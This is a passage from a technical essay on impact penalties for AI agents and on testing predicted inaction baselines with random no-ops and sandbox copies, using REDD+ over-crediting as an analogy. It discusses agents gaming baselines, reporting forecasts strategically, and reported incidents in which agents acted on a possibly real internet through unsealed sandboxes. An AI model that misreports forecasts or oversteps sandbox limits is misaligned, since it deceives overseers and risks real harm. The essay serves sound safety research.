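People have faced a similar incentive, and researchers have measured what happened. Under a scheme called REDD+, projects that protect tropical forest sell carbon credits, which buyers use to offset their own emissions. Leaving carbon conversion aside, the credits depend on

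avoided deforestation = predicted deforestation without the project − observed deforestation

In the first generation of projects, developers predicted their own baselines using methods that a certifier had approved. As West (2025) puts it, the more "catastrophic" the baseline, the more credits a project can claim. An agent likewise gains from predicting that the world would have been worse without it. Its gain stops once the penalty reaches zero, whereas a developer can keep claiming more credits.

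*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), a study led by Thales West, compared projects with synthetic controls, which are weighted combinations of unprotected areas chosen to resemble each project. In an article for the forestry research organization CIFOR, the study's researchers estimate that 5.4 million of 89 million expected credits, or 6.1%, matched real reductions. They blame baselines that developers could stretch.

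Verra, which certified the projects, called this study and an earlier one by West's group unreliable. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) criticized the study in more detail in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, though one of them sits on a Verra advisory group. They pointed out that the projects issued 65 million credits, not 89 million. Correcting this and another calculation error raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. They also found that 24 of the 30 synthetic controls failed standard checks. Three of the four areas matched to one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were mostly savanna.

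Their objection to the satellite data also applies to impact penalties. If the data detect a share D of real deforestation and wrongly report deforestation in a share F of intact forest, then

measured difference = (D − F) · true difference

This error shrinks the difference between the two branches even though it is identical in both, whereas an error that added the same amount to each would cancel. With the error rates from one study of drier African forests, 0.19 and 0.08, a project that stopped all deforestation would seem to have stopped 11% of it. With the data providers' own rates for wet tropical forests, it would seem to have stopped 83%.

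Later studies tested these objections. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, including West, combined six evaluations of 44 projects in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026). They found that 36 of the projects reduced deforestation, but that together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Without the nine largest issuers, the ratio was about 4. A global forest map detected more deforestation inside the projects than the developers' own maps did, the opposite of what the critics had suggested. West's 2023 study used a different map, but evaluations based on this one also found too many credits.

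Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, addressed the objection that outsiders overlook local threats to a forest. The developers of 23 projects had together claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the researchers estimated, and two projects accounted for about half of the claimed total. Five projects had claimed too little. The researchers then assumed a hidden factor as influential as accessibility, the strongest factor they had measured. Under that assumption, 13 projects would still have claimed too much, and 6 would have done so if the hidden factor were three times as strong. A 2025 study described by the German research center iDiv used a different measure and found that 19% of 66 project units met their reported emissions targets.

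The evidence that developers claimed too much is strong, though the size of the problem remains disputed. It is harder to show that they did so for profit. The comparison areas they chose were easier to reach and had less forest than the projects, which raised the predicted deforestation. Some of this mismatch would probably occur without any financial motive, because conservation projects are often in remote places that few people want to clear. However, Swinfield and colleagues found that for most projects another approved method, or different settings, could have given a more credible estimate. They conclude that this freedom of choice contributed to the excess, since developers and certifiers both earned more from higher baselines.

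Developers could have produced this result without lying, simply by choosing the most favorable of several defensible forecasts. An agent that can generate many forecasts of what would happen if it did nothing could do the same. The ratios don't carry over to AI agents, which have different incentives and make predictions differently.

### The task also needs an accurate model

The main argument against self-serving mispredictions is that the agent also uses its world model to do its task, so a model distorted to lower the penalty will also make wrong predictions about the task. In the formula for mixed training, this works like an increase in c, the weight on prediction error, and so reduces the bias.

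The argument is strongest if one dynamics model predicts both branches and the task depends on the same facts. A robot whose model falsely predicts that vases fall by themselves will also expect them to fall when it walks past or carries one. It will take needless detours or drop things, and its experience will correct the model.

Task performance limits false predictions less when the task doesn't use them. In AUP, the no-op's value for an auxiliary goal has its own entry in the Q-table, and the agent could get that entry completely wrong without performing any worse at its task. The 2023 survey also mentions studies in which greater model accuracy brought diminishing gains in performance, so a model that is already good enough could drift without hurting performance much.

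The Mythos 5 incident shows that a task may depend very little on the question that matters for impact. The model needed to predict accurately how servers would respond, and it did, but it could still make progress if it was wrong about whether they belonged to real companies. On five occasions, it noticed signs that the internet was real and reasoned that its next step would succeed either way.

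The agent's need for accuracy does not protect against strategic misstatement, because the agent can plan with its correct forecast and report a different one.

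## Testing and correcting a predicted baseline

A designer can check a forecast only against what happened, so even perfect predictions of the task don't show that the counterfactual baseline is right. Wang and colleagues similarly say that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to use. They also note models that share data can fail together, so a second model trained on the same records is a weak check on the first.

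Better evidence has to come from observing what happens when the agent doesn't act. The agent can occasionally do nothing, or the designer can run a copy of the environment without the agent.

### Doing nothing at random

At each step, the agent chooses an action and its model records a forecast of what would happen under a no-op. A random number generator then replaces the chosen action with a no-op on, say, 5% of steps, and the designer compares the forecasts for those steps with what happened. Because these steps are random, the greenhouse robot will be idle in storms as well as in calm weather, which removes the confounding in its ordinary records.

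The designer should record the intended action too. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a randomized trial that accounts for the agent's intention. A baseline could be about right on average but too low whenever a robot is about to walk through a vase. Sorting the trials by intended action would reveal this error.

Estimating a probability p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, takes about

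n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/m²

trials. For an event with a probability of 10% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is about 860. If the greenhouse robot is idle for one random hour in twenty, it completes 438 trials a year, so it needs about two years.

Even then, the designer has checked only an average. A model that predicts a 16% damage rate for every hour would match the overall rate, although the true rate is 2% in calm hours and 30% in stormy ones. The designer therefore has to check different situations separately, with separate trials for each.

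A different calculation applies to rare harms. If n trials pass without an event, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is about 3/n. Showing that inaction causes harm less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a single event. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, those 3,000 trials will cause three accidents on average. That may be acceptable for panes of glass, but not for a car on a winding road. For such tasks, a designer would have to run the trials in a simulator or test a safer default than inaction.

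Both calculations assume independent trials, and ten idle hours in one storm tell the designer much less than ten idle hours in ten storms.

Most random no-ops also fall on steps where little is at stake. If a robot is about to break something on one step in 500, and 5% of steps are random no-ops, a relevant trial occurs about once in 10,000 steps, so 860 of them take about 8.6 million steps. The designer can insert no-ops more often when the robot is about to break something, but must record the probability used each time to weight the trials correctly. Even then, the trials can't provide evidence about states the agent never reaches.

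A trial also tests the predicted next state more directly than its attainable utility. After the no-op, the designer can observe the state, but the utility attainable from it is still an estimate unless the agent goes on to pursue the auxiliary goal. Even then, the result may be only a lower bound, because a better policy might have achieved more. The designer also can't learn how the action and no-op branches are coupled from any number of trials, since each trial follows only one of them.

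The designer has to decide what counts as doing nothing before seeing any results. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes charging for an agent's side effects, makes the default action part of a contract. Otherwise, the agent's operator could wait to see the charge and then choose the default that minimizes the measured effect.

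### Copying the environment

A software agent often works in a sandbox, a set of files and programs isolated from the rest of the computer. The designer can save the sandbox, let the agent act in one copy and do nothing in another, and compare the two. The second copy provides a real inaction branch for whatever the sandbox contains, starting from the exact state the agent was in. SafeLife's side-effect score uses such a branch. Wainwright and Eckersley note that in levels without random events, two inaction runs match exactly, so the agent caused any difference that appears in the run where it acts.

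Copying also captures the later behavior of programs the agent has started. Suppose the agent launches a script that will delete files in an hour, and then does nothing. If the designer saves a copy just before the launch and runs both branches for two hours, the files are deleted only in the branch where the agent launched the script.

Copying a running system used to be slow, but several systems from 2026 have made it much faster. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. In tests with a coding agent, saving took 10.83 milliseconds and returning to an earlier state took 1.86 milliseconds on average. The saving happened while the language model was preparing its next step. DeltaBox can start up to 64 copies from one state. It restores files and the memory of running programs together, because a program might otherwise rely on a file that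 no longer exists.

The savings are larger for heavier software. In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied a running chip-design program in 1.03 seconds, while saving and reloading it took 86.5 seconds. Because the copies share any memory that none of them has changed, six copies together used 12.2 gigabytes instead of 27.9 after each had done some work of its own. At these speeds, running an inaction branch long enough to show delayed effects is likely to take more time than creating it.

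A copy may still differ from the original in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of an environment in which tools fail at random, and restored each state five times. A fixed program replaced the language model, so the agent added no randomness. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time.

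The snapshots had left out the program's position in its stream of random numbers. When the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original. The final grade was the same in every condition, so checking only the grade would not have revealed the problem.

If a designer compared the live run with a restored no-op branch, a fault like this would make chance differences look like the agent's effects. Running both branches in copies of the same snapshot is safer. The designer can also repeat the agent's actual action in a third copy. If the result doesn't match the live run, the snapshot is incomplete.

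Rerunning the real system isn't enough by itself to establish what would have happened. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) compared ways of estimating what an AI-controlled system would have done after a different request. In 100 test cases, a method designed to generate counterfactuals came closer to the truth than reruns did. A likely reason is that a rerun encounters new chance events.

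If the designer can't control the chance events, a placebo comparison can measure their effect. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses one to test whether a different action would have rescued a failed run. It restores the state before the action, tries the replacement five times, and subtracts the success rate of five runs that repeat the original action. For a baseline, the placebo would compare two no-op branches. In the example where a person knocks over a vase 10% of the time, two such branches with fresh random events differ 18% of the time, so a designer who found the same figure for watering the plant would know that it was noise. But the placebo works better as a test than as part of a penalty. Blocking the person's way gives a difference of only 10%, so subtracting the placebo would leave −8%, and the agent would still have an incentive to interfere.

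A sandbox also excludes most of what people care about. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends rollback to remote services by recording how to undo each change, such as an edit to a database. It rejects requests that it can't undo, and it adds 1% to 3% to the time agents take to finish a task. But it can run two versions of a service side by side only if the service itself can create separate branches. Otherwise, it cuts the copied sandbox off from the service so that the branches don't interfere with each other. The agent therefore still has to predict how an email would affect its readers or how an outage would affect customers.

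A designer who wants to try an action in a sandboxed copy first also has to seal the sandbox. In the September 2026 incidents involving Claude models, the supposedly simulated network had a live internet connection, so trying the same actions in a copy of it would have caused real harm.

For everything inside the sandbox, copying removes the error in predicting which state inaction leads to, but not any error in the value the agent assigns to that state.

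### A recommender with a learned baseline

People can't be copied, so an agent that affects them needs a model of how they would otherwise have behaved. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built an impact penalty around such a model. They wanted to stop a recommender trained for long-term engagement from shifting users' preferences toward whatever is easiest to satisfy. Since a feed has to show something, their baseline was a recommender that shows random content.

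Let x be the item a user picks, u the user's current preferences, and u′ the preferences the same user would have had with random content. Engagement is x · u, which is high when the item matches the preferences. The penalty at each step is

x · u − x · u′

so it is large when users engage with items that would otherwise have left them cold. A second penalty replaces u′ with the user's initial preferences. With the weights the researchers chose, subtracting both penalties from engagement is equivalent to maximizing the sum of three scores: the engagement of the chosen items under the current, initial and baseline preferences.

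The learned model estimates u′ in two stages. One network infers a user's initial preferences from their choices, and another predicts how those preferences would have developed with random content. The training data contained only the content shown and the choices made, which a real platform would record, but the researchers also had to assume a rule that connects preferences to choices. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could compare the estimates with the true preferences.

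On held-out data, the model predicted users' next preferences about as well as a calculation based on exact knowledge of how the users worked. Its counterfactual estimates were somewhat worse. The table shows totals over ten-step interactions for recommenders trained entirely on the learned model.

| Engagement under | No penalty: true | No penalty: estimated | Penalty: true | Penalty: estimated |
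|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Baseline preferences | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty raised the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52 and reduced engagement by about 14%. A recommender trained on the true users with exact baselines reached 16.05, so relying on the learned model lowered the sum only slightly. The SafeLife experiments had no comparison of this kind. In this one, the learned model replaced the users as well as the baseline, so the difference reflects both substitutions.

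The model was least accurate for the recommender trained without the penalty, which most needed correcting. For that recommender, the true difference between engagement under current and baseline preferences was 6.40 + 1.83 = 8.2, but the model estimated it at 5.0. With the penalty, the true difference was 1.1 and the estimate was 1.4. The error without the penalty probably comes mainly from the baseline, because the other two scores depend on the same predicted choices and were much closer to the truth. Carroll and colleagues warn that estimates can be less accurate when a new recommender leads users far from the situations in the training data, which is a plausible explanation. Training to reduce a penalty can't explain the error, because this recommender was trained without one.

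The model ranked the two recommenders correctly despite the error, but its training data were favorable. In half of the records, the recommender showed exactly the baseline's content 80% of the time, whereas a trained agent might choose a no-op on only 1% of steps. The simulated users were also much simpler than real people.

Nobody seems to have tested the penalty on real users. The review in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) cites the study as an example of learning from data how preferences change, instead of taking a model from psychology or research on how opinions spread.

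*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a real platform. A temporary campaign led to lasting changes in engagement, and the evidence suggests this was because the recommender adapted to how users responded. This complicates the use of random no-ops in systems that keep learning. A few days of random content could change what the recommender does afterward, so later trials would not start from an undisturbed system. A separate group of users who only ever see random content would avoid this, as long as the recommender doesn't learn from them.

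### Safeguards that keep the agent's own model

Many agents work in environments that nobody can copy, and they can take only a few random no-ops. The designer can still reduce some errors by choosing how the agent's model learns and makes predictions.

Predicting both branches with one model and the same random numbers removes any error the branches share and keeps differences in luck from looking like impact. Errors that affect only one branch remain, as when the robot smashes a vase that the model wrongly predicted would fall anyway. The method also assumes that sharing random numbers correctly matches chance events across the branches, and it can't help a model that ignores its action input.

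Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, build the cancellation into training. From each starting state, they run every candidate first action with the same chance events and the same later actions. They subtract the average outcome and train a network to predict only each action's effect relative to the others. The subtraction removes anything that happens whatever the agent does, so the network doesn't have to predict it. In four simulated control tasks with 64 irrelevant random variables mixed into the observations, the network ranked actions better than models that predicted complete futures.

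This is close to Turner and colleagues' suggestion to learn the difference between an action and the no-op directly. The subtracted average is the same for both, so it cancels when a designer subtracts the no-op's predicted effect from the action's. But the method discards the no-op's absolute value, which the original AUP penalty uses to set its scale. It also assumes that the agent follows one fixed policy after the first action, whereas attainable utility assumes that the agent pursues each goal as well as it can. Finally, the method needs an environment that the designer can restart from the same state, such as a copied sandbox. The version that learns from ordinary records remains untested.

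Training the predictor only on prediction error keeps penalized reward from directly influencing the baseline, provided that the designer also uses a stop-gradient and doesn't compute the penalty from text the agent writes. It doesn't fix errors caused by scarce or unrepresentative data, and the agent's behavior still determines which no-ops are recorded. Random no-ops reduce both problems, so combining the two measures works better than using either alone.

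**Fixing the predictor before penalized training begins** goes further, because neither the penalty nor the agent's later behavior can then change the baseline. Turner and colleagues did this in SafeLife. But every error the predictor has at that point remains, and the agent has unlimited time to find it. In the example with ten vases, the agent can learn over many episodes to break the vase whose baseline is most underestimated, and the error will never shrink. A predictor that kept learning from random no-ops would eventually correct it.

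A fixed predictor also goes out of date. Suppose the greenhouse panes weaken with age, so that the hourly chance of damage if the robot does nothing rises from 16% to 25%. For a goal worth 1 if the panes are intact, the predicted baseline stays at 0.84 while the true value falls to 0.75. If the penalty uses observed outcomes, this overestimate gives the robot a new incentive to interfere.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the predictor fixed during each stretch of training and update it between stretches, using only random no-ops. The designer can set aside some of these no-op trials to check whether an update is due. Setting aside 145 gives about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 16% to 25%. The greenhouse robot would take four months to collect that many, and its baseline would remain wrong until then.
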